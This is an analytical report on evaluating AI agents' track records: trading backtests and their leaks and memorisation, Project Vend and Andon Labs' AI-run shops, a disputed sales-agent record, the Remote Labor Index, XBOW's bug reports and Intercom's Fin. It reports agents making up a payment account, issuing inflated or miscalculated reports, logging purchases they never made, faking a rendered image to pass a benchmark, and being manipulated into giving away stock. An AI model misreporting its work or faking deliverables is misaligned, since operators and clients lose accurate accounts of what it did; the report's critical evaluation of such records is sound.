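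Other features of the backtests were more informative. Volatility and the largest fall from a peak were significant predictors, and a machine-learning model that combined many features explained 17 per cent of the variation. A strategy's risk seems to carry over to new data better than its profitability does.

### Strategies that a language model finds for itself

An agent that invents its own strategies can overfit much faster than a person. Gencay measured this by asking GPT-4.1 for 100 strategies for trading large American stocks. The model could see results from 2017 to 2021, but those from 2022 to 2025 were hidden until the search ended. Claude Sonnet 5 then did the same task. Another test used 39 funds holding shares, bonds, commodities and currencies, with 2007 to 2016 available for the search and 2017 to 2025 hidden.

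| Market | Strategy | Sharpe ratio in search period | Sharpe ratio in held-back period | Held-back return (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stocks | GPT-4.1's best | 1.69 | 0.18 | 4.7 |
| Stocks | Claude Sonnet 5's best | 0.44 | −0.33 | −29 |
| Stocks | S&P 500 fund | 0.98 | 0.67 | 51.5 |
| 39 funds | Agent's best | 0.37 | −0.23 | −21 |
| 39 funds | S&P 500 fund | 0.42 | 0.85 | 249 |
| 39 funds | Random weights | −0.57 | 0.55 | 23 |

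GPT-4.1's best strategy bought stocks that had fallen, using a momentum indicator and trading volume. It beat the index fund in the search period. But with 102 recorded trials, its deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, below the usual threshold of 0.95, and most of its advantage later disappeared. The probability of overfitting was only 1 per cent, because the strategy still ranked well among candidates that mostly lost money. In the 39-fund test, the probability of overfitting was 80 per cent, calculated before anyone looked at the held-back years, and the agent's choice lost money in those years.

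Gencay certifies a strategy if the 95 per cent interval for its Sharpe ratio on held-back data lies above zero. No strategy found by a language model passed. Two passive benchmarks passed, the S&P 500 fund and an equal split among the 39 funds, so the standard can be met, but their test covered nine years. Over the four years of the stock test, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.5, so the index fund's 0.67 would probably have failed too.

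Failing therefore means that the evidence of skill is too weak, not that there is no skill. In five further runs of GPT-4.1 on stocks, every chosen strategy gained between 26 and 33 per cent in the held-back years, but none passed after correction for the number of trials. An investor would have earned more from the index fund. The random portfolio gained 23 per cent, which shows that a profit on held-back data can come from holding assets that rose.

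The search used only price and volume data and two models. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and far stronger models have appeared since, so the results can't show what today's agents would find. Gencay also tested his own gold trading system the same way. It gained 34 per cent in the years he developed it on, then lost 13 per cent over the next nine years, while gold gained 257 per cent.

### Information from the future

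Gencay then deliberately added a strategy that used each stock's return for the next day. Its Sharpe ratio was 35 in the search period and 51.5 in the held-back period, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00, the maximum. It also passed the test for overfitting. Holding back data exposes a strategy that fitted one period by accident, but it doesn't expose this one, because leaked future returns help equally in every period.

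Anyone would suspect a Sharpe ratio of 35, but a smaller leak of future data can produce a believable one. A trader in a single asset who knows the next day's direction on one day in five, and guesses on the others, would have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 2.6. Many readers would accept that as evidence of an excellent strategy.

Experts can miss such errors. Swedroe's *Machine Learning Can't Pick Winning Funds* describes a 2023 article in the *Journal of Financial Economics* that reported that machine learning could pick mutual funds with an excess return of 2.4 per cent a year after all costs. Two years later, other researchers traced the result to a coding error that had given the algorithms future information.

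The choice of investments can also leak future information into a backtest. According to Xu and colleagues, the backtest of FinCon, another published agent, was limited to companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined. Nobody could have known at the start of the test which companies would get that much coverage. The effect on returns is unknown.

#### A headline five minutes too early

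News is especially easy to mistime. American stock markets normally close at 16:00 New York time, and companies often publish their results just afterwards. If a backtest matches headlines to prices by calendar date, it pairs a 16:05 headline with that day's 16:00 price, so the simulated trader buys on the news five minutes before it is published.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* measures the effect with a simple rule on data from 2026. The rule buys a stock for a day after a headline reports better results than expected or a raised outlook, and bets against it after the opposite. It earned 32.0 basis points per trade over 444 trades when headlines were matched by date, but lost 6.7 per trade over 458 trades when headlines were replayed at their minute of publication and orders were filled at the next opening price. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close.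 Trades on those headlines earned an average of 103.0 basis points when matched by date but lost 8.3 when timed correctly.

The damage depends on the price at which the simulator fills orders. Wang, who built the benchmark, also let agents using GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash see the evening's headlines before deciding, but still filled their orders at the next open, when prices already reflected the news. Their returns averaged 1.4 points lower than with correct timing (95 per cent interval −4.4 to 1.9), so seeing the news early didn't measurably help.

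#### Testing for leaks directly

Statistical tests can't find a leak, so the simulation needs a separate check. One approach is to make leaks impossible. In Gencay's system, the model can build strategies only from approved tools, none of which can reach future data. Telling the model in the prompt to ignore the future is a much weaker safeguard, because a strategy the model writes can still use whatever data the software makes available.

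Wang tests a finished run by picking a day, replacing every later price and headline with random ones, and rebuilding the prompts the agent received up to that day. If any prompt changes, future information must have reached it. The test reuses the agent's recorded replies, so it requires no model calls.

The check's results depended on which days it tested. Wang planted four kinds of leak in each of 12 recorded runs, such as showing the next day's return or reading headline times four hours early. With the software's standard test days, the check missed 12 of the 48 leaks, all in the 2026 runs. The agents made decisions only every fifth trading day, and none of that year's standard test days fell on a decision day. After Wang moved the tests to decision days, the check caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms.

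### When the model remembers the test period

Even if a simulation supplies only information that was available on each simulated date, the model's training data may have included later accounts of the period. Checking the prompts cannot detect this, because the information is in the model itself.

Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real moves was 0.69, where 1 means exactly the right order and 0 means no relation. It got the direction right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. The 2022 correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for the small Llama 3.2 3B. For dates after Luna's training data ended, its correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero.

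A model that remembers a backtest period may not profit from that memory. When GPT-5.6 Luna forecast the next 20 days from market data, adding the companies' names didn't improve its forecasts. Across 43 pairs of runs, agents that saw real names and dates earned 1.3 points more than agents that didn't, but mainly because they held more of the market. Memory seems to have added little in this setting, though an agent with a different prompt, or one that reasons for longer about what happened in a given month, might make more use of it.

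*Profit Mirage*, a paper on published trading agents, provides evidence in the other direction. According to Sury's summary in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the best agents lost at least half their performance when tested on periods after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Many had no measurable advantage left. Xu and colleagues warn that market conditions also differ between the two periods, so a fall in performance alone can't prove that the model was relying on memorised market history. The agents' strategies may have suited the earlier years.

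Replacing names and dates with codes reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A 34 per cent fall in five weeks, followed by a rapid recovery, is recognisable as early 2020 without labels. Researchers can also train models only on text from before a given date, though few trading studies use such models.

The simplest remedy is to test only on dates after the model's training cutoff, but this gives up most of the long history that makes a backtest attractive. Claude Haiku 5.5's training data run to June 2026, which left five months of unseen market history by the end of November. A test of that length can reliably detect only an annual Sharpe ratio of about 3.9 or more. The unseen period starts over with each new model, so a backtest of a recent model is rarely both long and limited to dates the model could not have memorized.

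### What published backtests report

In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, Zhang (2026) counted how often researchers guard against these problems. He chose 91 papers on trading with language models and published his predictions and scoring rules before reading the results. Of the 75 papers that contained a trading test, 51 per cent deducted no trading costs, 40 per cent deducted a flat rate, and 9 per cent estimated costs from market data. Only five papers made some deduction for costs, controlled for the model's memory and counted the trials.

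Three of his five predictions failed.

| Prediction | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 per cent of papers report how many trials they ran, and under 5 per cent correct for it | 40 and 9 per cent | Failed |
| The median test lasts 12 months or less | 12 months | Held |
| Shorter tests report higher Sharpe ratios | No detectable link | Failed |
| Most tests that may overlap the model's training data have no control for it | 50 of 51 | Held |
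| Papers that deduct costs report lower Sharpe ratios | Median of 1.62 against 3.46, from too few papers | Failed |

The 40 per cent overstates disclosure, because 13 of the 23 papers that gave a count without correcting for it had counted repeated runs of a single configuration. Repeated runs measure how consistent an agent is, not how many alternatives the researchers rejected. Without those counts, 23 per cent of papers disclosed their search or corrected for it. The predictions about Sharpe ratios failed for lack of data, because only 13 papers gave a usable figure in the abstract or conclusion, and only two of those had not deducted costs.

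The median ratio among the 13 was 2.0. Over a 12-month test, the best of only 25 independent strategies without skill would, on average, have about the same ratio. A typical headline figure is therefore little evidence of skill unless the paper reports how many attempts preceded it.

Zhang took the papers from his own collection, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. Language models scored them. A program confirmed that every quotation the models gave as evidence appeared in the paper, but it couldn't confirm that they had interpreted it correctly, and a second scoring covered only 18 papers. Zhang also sells research tools in this area. Still, Xu and colleagues reached a similar view from a separate sample of 18 studies, none of which fully dealt with the timing of information, the model's memory or the selection of settings.

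#### Longer tests of the same strategies

Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, tested whether short backtests on a few well-known stocks had understated or overstated the agents' abilities. They built a test framework called FINSABER and ran published strategies, in which a language model decides when to buy and sell, over two decades and more than 100 stocks. The advantages reported in earlier papers shrank substantially. The strategies trailed a passive investor in rising markets because they were too cautious, and they lost heavily in falling markets because they were too aggressive.

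The models' training data probably covered most of those two decades, which should have improved their results. They did poorly anyway, which makes the negative result more convincing. But it applies only to the strategies and models tested at the time, and newer ones could do better.

*The Alpha Illusion*, a position paper by Ye and colleagues (2026), argues that the excess returns reported for language-model traders are not evidence for deployment until researchers have ruled out such biases. Applied strictly, this standard would disqualify almost every backtest, because nobody outside the developer can show that a model wasn't trained on text about the test period. That seems too strict for research, where people can still use a flawed test to decide what to try next. But it is a sensible rule for someone about to hand over money, because trusting a bad backtest could lose them far more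 than waiting for better evidence.

### JPMorgan's allocation agents

In July 2026, JPMorgan strategists published a backtest of eight agents that divided money between stocks and bonds. According to EMARKETER's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation*, the agents used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to classify the state of the economy, for example as stagflation (high inflation with weak growth), and then chose the split. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) reported that all eight beat the bank's own rule-based system and a portfolio of 60 per cent stocks and 40 per cent bonds.

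In *AI基金经理更厉害？*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, 李 reports that the best agent beat the 60/40 portfolio by a small margin, 0.7 percentage points a year over 20 years, with lower volatility. If the yearly gap between the two had a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error over 20 years would be 0.67 points and the t-statistic only about 1, before any correction for picking the best of eight agents. The eight wins aren't independent either, since all the agents faced the same 20 years.

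Memory could account for the whole lead. The simulation included 2008, when American stocks lost 37 per cent and bonds gained about 5 per cent. An agent that cut its stocks to about a third for 2008, and held the 60/40 portfolio in all the other years, would have finished the 20 years with roughly the same lead. Every large language model's training data includes accounts of that crash. Shaw (2026), in *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried*, reports that the researchers could not rule out that the agents had in effect cheated. A year-by-year breakdown would help show whether memory was responsible. Memory would be the most likely explanation if the lead came almost entirely from famous crashes, but it would be harder to explain a small lead in most years that way.

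The strategists were more cautious than many of the headlines about their work. They warned that the results did not prove AI can consistently beat markets, and wrote that they remained "wary to hand off asset allocation decision-making to an agent". An operator who cites this backtest as proof that agents can manage money claims more than the bank did.

### What to ask for alongside a backtest

Zhang proposes that every trading result should come with six pieces of information:

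- the dates of the test and the number of investments
- the model, its training cutoff, and whether the test falls after it
- the costs deducted, and the cost at which the profit would disappear
- the number of strategies, prompts and settings tried
- a result corrected for that number
- a comparison with a benchmark or with random choices of a similar kind.

The break-even cost is particularly useful because readers can compare it with actual trading costs. Wang tested a strategy that ranked stocks by the tone of their headlines, as judged by GPT-5.6 Luna. The ranking slightly predicted the next day's returns, but 82 per cent of the top-ranked stocks changed every day. A cost of 2.7 basis points on each purchase and sale would have cancelled the gain.

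Zhang's list has no item for leaks in the data, so a checker should add one and ask for the results of a test like Wang's.

The operator's five-year backtest would do badly on this list. If the agent's model was trained on text up to the end of 2025, every simulated day falls before the cutoff, and reanalysis can't show how the agent would have traded without knowledge of that period. The high t-statistic rules out only luck. Even if the operator can show that the data didn't leak, the backtest is still very weak evidence of skill.

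### What a backtest is still good for

Backtests are more useful for rejecting agents than for approving them. Hindsight, data leaks and memorization usually inflate the results, so an agent that trails an index fund over many years despite these advantages is a poor candidate for real money. One bad year is much weaker evidence, since a sound strategy can easily have one.

Backtests can also show how an agent behaves, which takes far less data than showing that it is profitable. In Wang's tests, a prompt rule requiring 30 per cent cash in uncertain or falling markets cut the share of money that GPT-5.6 Luna held in stocks by 30.3 percentage points on average. The share fell in all six pairs of runs, but six pairs were far too few to show whether the rule raised or lowered returns. An operator can use such runs to check whether an agent obeys its limits, how much it trades, and what it does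 in a crash. However, an agent that recognises a past crash may behave better than it would in a new one.

A backtest can also help in planning a live test. It gives a rough estimate of how much the agent's daily returns vary around the benchmark, and therefore of how many live days the test will need. If they vary by 2.5 per cent a day, as in the 84 per cent example, the test would need nearly seven years to reliably detect a true excess return of 0.15 per cent a day. An operator who knows this can choose a less volatile strategy before spending any money.

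## Records of shops, sales and paid tasks

A checker can compare a trading account with an index fund over the same days, but shops have no such index. The checker could instead compare an AI-run shop's profit with what a person would have earned in the same premises, or with what a fixed rule would have earned by restocking the best sellers and charging 50 per cent over cost. Customers also matter more than in trading, because some people visit an AI-run shop out of curiosity or to see whether they can trick it. With paid tasks, someone must also decide what counts as finished work.

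### Project Vend

Anthropic ran its office shop with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. In the first phase, in spring 2025, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and nicknamed Claudius managed the shop in San Francisco, which consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout iPad. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and, without the agent's knowledge, also acted as the wholesaler.

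The shop lost money. Anthropic reported that it lost money fastest when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Customers also persuaded Claudius to give them discount codes, and it offered 25 per cent off to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. For a time it told people to pay into an account it had made up. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that costs $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind, a mistake that would not appear in any ledger.

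The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's chart of the shop's weekly profits, which has heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. Almost everything else had changed along with the models, so the chart alone doesn't show that newer models had learned to run a shop.

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
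| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 |
| Tools | Web search, notes, messages to Andon Labs | Also a web browser, a customer database, purchase costs always on display, and payment links |
| Procedure | Quoted prices without research | Had to check prices and delivery times first |
| Agents | One | A shopkeeper, a manager and a merchandise maker |
| Sites | San Francisco | Two machines in San Francisco, plus New York and London |
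| Customers | Pressed hard for discounts | Had begun to tire of pressing |

Anthropic's account of the second phase, *Project Vend* (2025), acknowledges that the phases were not clearly separated, because the team kept changing the system throughout. The company considers the compulsory price checks one of the most effective changes. That is plausible, but no site used either the checks or the new model alone. Running Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools at one site and Sonnet 4.5 with the same tools at another would have given some idea of how much of the improvement came from the model.

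People also did a lot of the work. Claudius had to check with a person before buying anything, and staff rescued the agents from bad deals, including a contract to fix the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. A laser etching machine that Andon Labs bought helped make some of the metal cubes profitable. Anthropic did not publish the costs behind its profit figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the shop paid for the machine, the inference or anyone's time.

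#### The manager's figures

The manager was another Claude agent, named Seymour Cash. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. But it also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the whole price of an item, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The manager would have looked like a success if Anthropic had tracked only discounts and free items. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite the manager.

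The manager's reports were unreliable. After a night of increasingly mystical messages with Claudius, the manager announced a rise from nothing to "$527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents", although the shops were in three cities on two continents. A more sober report gave a revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The gap should have been $12,350.80. The $63.55 error hardly matters to the business, but it suggests that the model wrote the figure without calculating it. A reader would also be less likely to question this figure than the claim of an infinite pipeline.

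#### Different customers, different results

Anthropic's employees had spent months trying to trick Claudius, and by the second phase many had lost interest in getting deals. That change would have improved profits even if the agent had stayed the same.

To find tougher customers, Anthropic handed control of Claudius to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tested the set-ups from both phases and found ways to get free goods. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire inventory, and the machine went bankrupt. The trial is good evidence that the agent was easy to exploit, but we can't infer much from it about what the agent would earn in an ordinary workplace, where few people would spend their day trying to get free snacks.

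### Andon Labs' later shops

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said in June 2026 that the vending machine at Anthropic was running so well that "I don't actually think humans can do much better". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports the remark but gives no results from a person running a similar machine, which would be needed to support the claim.

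The same article describes a trial in which about 25 journalists at *Fortune* asked an Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. The agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before, and the supplies arrived just in time. A checker who looked only at the deliveries would have missed these errors, and one who relied on the agent's notes would have counted some purchases before they happened.

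#### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened on 18 April 2026. An agent called Mona manages it, and human baristas make the coffee. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* based its headline on revenue of 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in two weeks. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by 12 May the café had made $5,700 in sales and Mona had spent more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget. Mona's purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

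Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that a screen in the café showed a balance of 18,486 kronor in June, down from 300,000 on 15 March. The balance fell 94 per cent, but the figures are hard to interpret. At the exchange rate PYMNTS used, 300,000 kronor is about $31,800, about one and a half times the budget reported in May. Andon Labs may have added money in between, or the two figures may cover different things. The period also starts a month before the café opened, so it includes set-up costs, and some of the money presumably went on equipment that the café still owns. The model also changed from Google's Gemini to GPT-5.5, so the balance reflects the decisions of two agents.

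*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many days inference cost at least as much as the café took in. Set-up costs can't explain these later results. *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (Qahwa World, 2026) reported that the café had attracted 50 to 80 customers a day in its first weeks. Much of the early revenue probably came from the novelty of an AI-run café. Novelty raises a shop's revenue much as a rising market raises a trading account's returns, so a checker should give more weight to the months after the novelty has worn off.

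#### The San Francisco store

Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 with a three-year lease and $100,000. Its manager is Luna, an agent built on Claude. Thirteen days after the opening, Luna wrote in a blog post, *On Running a Real Business*, that revenue was growing, which is true of almost any shop that has just opened. *When an AI agent opens a new store* put total revenue in the early weeks at $2,000, while Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* put spending at about $13,000. By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 and revenue was far below the cost of inference, according to an SFGate article that Slashdot quotes.

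It is also unclear how much of the managing Luna does. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. In August, news outlets reported that Luna had fired an employee. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and Luna recommended dismissal, but people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

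These losses don't prove that the agents are bad managers. Many new cafés and gift shops lose money under experienced owners, and a person might have lost as much with the same lease. Andon Labs' other co-founder, Axel Backlund, says that Luna can do the separate tasks of buying stock, setting prices and finding staff, but may lack something more strategic. Having a person run a matching shop, or the same shop for a period, would help show whether the problem is the agent or the business.

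### A disputed sales record

Some companies sell agents that find potential customers, write to them and arrange meetings. These companies usually announce how much they earn from selling the agent, but a good human sales team can sell a poor agent for quite a while. Only the sales the agent makes for its users measure its ability.

11x, a start-up founded in 2022, sells sales agents of this kind and has raised more than $70 million. In a press release, its founder, Hasan Sukkar, said that each new "digital worker" would replace the work of 11 full-time employees. Tech.eu's *Founder of a16z-backed 11x steps down as CEO* (2025) describes a March 2025 news report that 11x had claimed customers it didn't have and put their logos on its website. Wilkins, in *Startup Reportedly Claimed Fake Clients as Its AI-Powered Sales Bot Flailed*, quotes a complaint that the products "barely worked". Sukkar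 stepped down as chief executive in May 2025, saying that different phases of growth need different leaders.

A customer logo is easy to check by phoning the customer, but a dispute over how many customers stayed is harder to settle. *AI Company Accused of Fraud*, by OnlyCFO, reports the accusation that 11x lost 70 to 80 per cent of the customers who signed up. The company replied that losses had been high among early customers but that its retention was now 79 per cent.

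Both figures could be correct. The reply concerns more recent customers, some of whom may not yet have had a chance to leave. The 79 per cent is also gross revenue retention, which is a share of revenue, not of customers. A vendor could report 79 per cent after losing every client but one, if that client had supplied 79 per cent of its revenue.

Annual revenue figures can mislead in a similar way. Suppose 100 customers sign yearly contracts for $12,000 each, which they can cancel after three months. The vendor can announce annual revenue of $1.2 million on the first day, but if 75 customers cancel as soon as they can, it will collect $525,000. A checker should ask for a list of every customer who ever signed, with the dates they joined and left and what they paid. A full list of trading agents exposes missing ones in the same way.

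### Sales after contact and sales caused by contact

Suppose a sales agent emails 5,000 people, 150 of them buy within three months, and the operator credits the agent with all 150 sales. Some of those people would have bought anyway, because they had seen an advertisement or were already talking to a salesperson. The overcount is worse if the agent is good at spotting likely buyers, since it can get credit for sales without persuading anyone.

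An operator can estimate how many sales an agent caused by leaving a randomly chosen group uncontacted. For example, the operator could pick 5,000 people at random from a list of 10,000 for the agent to email, and leave the rest alone. The two groups should then be alike on average in everything except the emails. If 150 people in the contacted group buy and 120 in the other group do too, the best estimate is that the agent caused 30 sales, a fifth of the 150 the operator claimed.

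Even that estimate is uncertain. The purchase rates are 3.0 and 2.4 per cent, and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.030 × 0.970/5,000 + 0.024 × 0.976/5,000) = 0.0032, or 0.32 percentage points.

The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from slightly below zero to 1.2 percentage points, or from about 2 fewer sales to 62 more. The operator would need about 11,500 people in each group to detect a true difference of 0.6 points 80 per cent of the time.

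For such a test to be reliable, the operator must compare everyone assigned to each group, including people who never opened the email, because people who open emails are already more likely to buy. If colleagues at a company talk to each other, the operator should randomly assign whole companies rather than individuals. The test also has to last long enough to show whether the emails created sales or just brought them forward. The count should exclude orders that buyers later cancelled.

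This comparison shows whether the agent is better than no contact. Testing a claim that an agent replaces 11 employees also requires a third random group, which human salespeople contact in the usual way, and the costs of the agent and the salespeople.

### What counts as a completed task

Suppose an operator reports that its agent completed 80 of 100 paid tasks. If the tasks were independent and typical of the agent's work, the uncertainty is easy to calculate. For a success rate p in n tasks, with z equal to 1.96, Wilson's 95 per cent interval is

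[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With p at 0.8 and n at 100, the interval runs from 71 to 87 per cent.

A checker then compares the report with the agent's logs and finds another 60 attempts, all of which failed. The operator had left them out as timeouts, cancelled orders and "test runs". The agent succeeded in 80 of 160 attempts, or 50 per cent, with a confidence interval from 42 to 58 per cent, which lies entirely below the first interval. A confidence interval accounts for luck among the reported tasks but not for tasks the operator removed.

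Refunds and repairs can lower the rate further.

| What counts as a success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| The operator's reported tasks | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| All attempts | 80 of 160 | 50% |
| Excluding 10 that clients refused or had refunded | 70 of 160 | 44% |
| Also excluding 14 that a person had to repair | 56 of 160 | 35% |

The right denominator depends on whether the 60 failures were separate jobs or earlier attempts at the same 100 jobs. If they were separate jobs, clients were let down 60 more times than the operator admitted. If they were earlier attempts, 80 per cent of clients still got what they paid for, and the 50 per cent success rate matters mainly to the operator, who had to pay for the extra attempts.

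Similar tasks, like trades made on the same day, provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If the 100 tasks came from five clients with 20 each, and results for the same client had a correlation of 0.2, they would carry about as much information as 21 independent tasks. The interval around 80 per cent would then run from 59 to 92 per cent.

### Three records of completed work

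The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of real freelance projects from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the company Scale AI. XBOW is a security company whose agent looks for software flaws and reports them through bug bounties, in which organisations reward outsiders for finding flaws. Fin is a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom, which has charged 99 cents for each conversation Fin resolves. The three records differ in who selects the tasks and who decides whether the agent succeeded.

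| | Remote Labor Index | XBOW | Fin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tasks | The benchmark's developers, from past freelance jobs | XBOW, from the schemes open to it | Customers with questions, and the business that sent them to Fin |
| Who judged success | Human evaluators | The organisations that received the reports | Intercom's software |
| Rework | Agents could revise before handing in | XBOW's staff reviewed reports before submission | Counted only if it shows up as a request for more help |
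| Refunds | None, since no client paid the agent | Not part of the ranking | Separate from a business's refunds to its own customers |
| Failed attempts | Counted | Searches that found nothing not counted | In the resolution rate, but not in the bill |

#### The Remote Labor Index

The benchmark contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000, and Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that they took professionals more than 6,000 hours. Evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief, and count the project as automated if they judge the agent's version at least as good.

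The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest scores, from early July 2026. The counts and intervals below are calculated from the published percentages and the total of 240 projects.

| Model | Automated | Projects | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 12 to 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 5 to 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 4 to 10% |

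The Decoder and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, give the top score as 16.1 per cent, a difference of about one project. Either figure is a steep rise from the 2.5 per cent the best agent scored in October 2025.

As in Project Vend, the harness improved along with the models. The newer agents could operate more than 30 professional programs, work on a project for up to 24 hours and revise their work after a second agent criticised it. The benchmark's developers say the criticism improved results, so some of the rise from 2.5 per cent is probably due to the harness.

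Success rates depended heavily on the judge. The developers built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models. It then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human judges passed, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the human share. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was supposed to come from its 3D model. Catching this required opening the 3D model in the right software, which AI judges still do badly. However, the automated judge ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it can help compare agents even though its success rates are much too high.

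A success rate also leaves out the cost of the failures. The budget for Fable 5 was $150 a project. If it had spent the full amount every time, 240 attempts would have cost $36,000, or about $947 for each of the 38 successes, while the average project was worth $600. Most projects used less than the full budget, so the true cost was lower, but a client would also have to pay someone to check all 240 results and redo 202 of them.

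*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the benchmark's projects are well defined and largely self-contained. A freelancer also has to find clients, clarify vague requests and respond when clients change their minds. The benchmark therefore gives a good estimate of how often an agent can finish a clearly specified project, but not of what it would earn as a freelancer.

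#### XBOW's bug reports

In June 2025 XBOW's agent reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a large bug-bounty platform. This is stronger evidence than most profit records in one respect, because the organisations that judged the reports had no reason to favour XBOW and would have wasted their security teams' time by accepting false ones.

However, the ranking depends on reputation points, which a company running its agent against many targets at once will collect faster than one person can. XBOW said it had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. Organisations had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303 but not yet fixed them, while 158 reports were still waiting for a decision. The other 470 or so presumably included duplicates of known flaws and reports that the organisations considered unimportant.

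The success rate is 12 per cent if only fixed flaws count and 41 per cent if accepted flaws count too. A duplicate report can also describe a real flaw, so someone assessing the agent's technical ability might count some duplicates, while a company that pays only for new flaws would not.

These rates all exclude targets where the agent found nothing. XBOW also chose where to look, and its staff reviewed the reports before submission, so the figures reflect the combined work of the agent and its reviewers. To estimate how well the agent would do on a new customer's software, a checker would need a list of targets chosen in advance, the number of flaws the agent found on each, and the number that human testers found in the same software.

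#### Payment for each resolved case

Charging only for resolved conversations gives a customer-service vendor a reason to build an agent that works, but also a reason to define "resolved" generously. Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Customers who leave may have their answer, or may have given up and phoned instead.

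Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations and the vendor's software marks 600 as resolved. In 200 of those, the customer confirmed the resolution, and in the other 400 the customer stopped replying. If a quarter of the silent customers had given up, the agent resolved only 500 conversations. At 99 cents per marked resolution, the business pays $594, or about $1.19 per actual resolution.

The business can estimate the true resolution rate by contacting a random sample of the silent customers and searching its records for their later calls, complaints and refunds. If it learned what happened to 100 of them and 25 had given up, the interval for the share who gave up would run from 18 to 34 per cent. The agent's resolution rate would then be between about 46 and 53 per cent, not the 60 per cent billed.

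The rate also depends on which questions the business sends to the agent. Password resets are much easier than disputed charges, so a high rate may only mean that staff got the difficult cases. If the business randomly sent half of all incoming questions to the agent and the other half to staff, both would get a similar mix. It could then compare how many customers in each half needed to get in touch again within, say, two weeks.

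## Designing a live test that can be trusted

Most faults in a track record can't be repaired afterwards. An operator who never fixed an end date can't prove later that day 60 was the plan, and nobody can compare an agent with identical copies that never ran. If the operator of the 84 per cent agent wants to start again and produce a credible record, much of the work comes before the first trade.

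### Writing and registering the plan

The operator first fills in every row of the claim template except the result, and adds the *smallest effect that matters*, which is the smallest lead over the comparison that would change someone's decision. If the agent's fees come to 2 per cent a year, a lead of 1 point before fees is worthless to a customer. The operator should choose the smallest effect before the test's length, because it largely determines how long the test must run. Someone who starts with a convenient length, such as 60 days, will end up testing for an effect so large that hardly any agent could show it.

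The operator then registers the plan, which means leaving a dated copy where nobody can quietly alter it. The plan lists the agents and their accounts, the main measure, the end date, the analysis, and the treatment of agents that stop early. To keep the plan private until the end, the operator can publish only its *hash*, a short string that software calculates from a file and that changes if anyone edits a single character. When the operator releases the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of whether the harness affects how well models follow banking conduct rules, hashed its hypotheses and tests before any run. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) relied instead on the dated public history of its code. That is weaker evidence because authors can set the dates in such a history,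 so an outsider should save a copy on the day the plan is posted.

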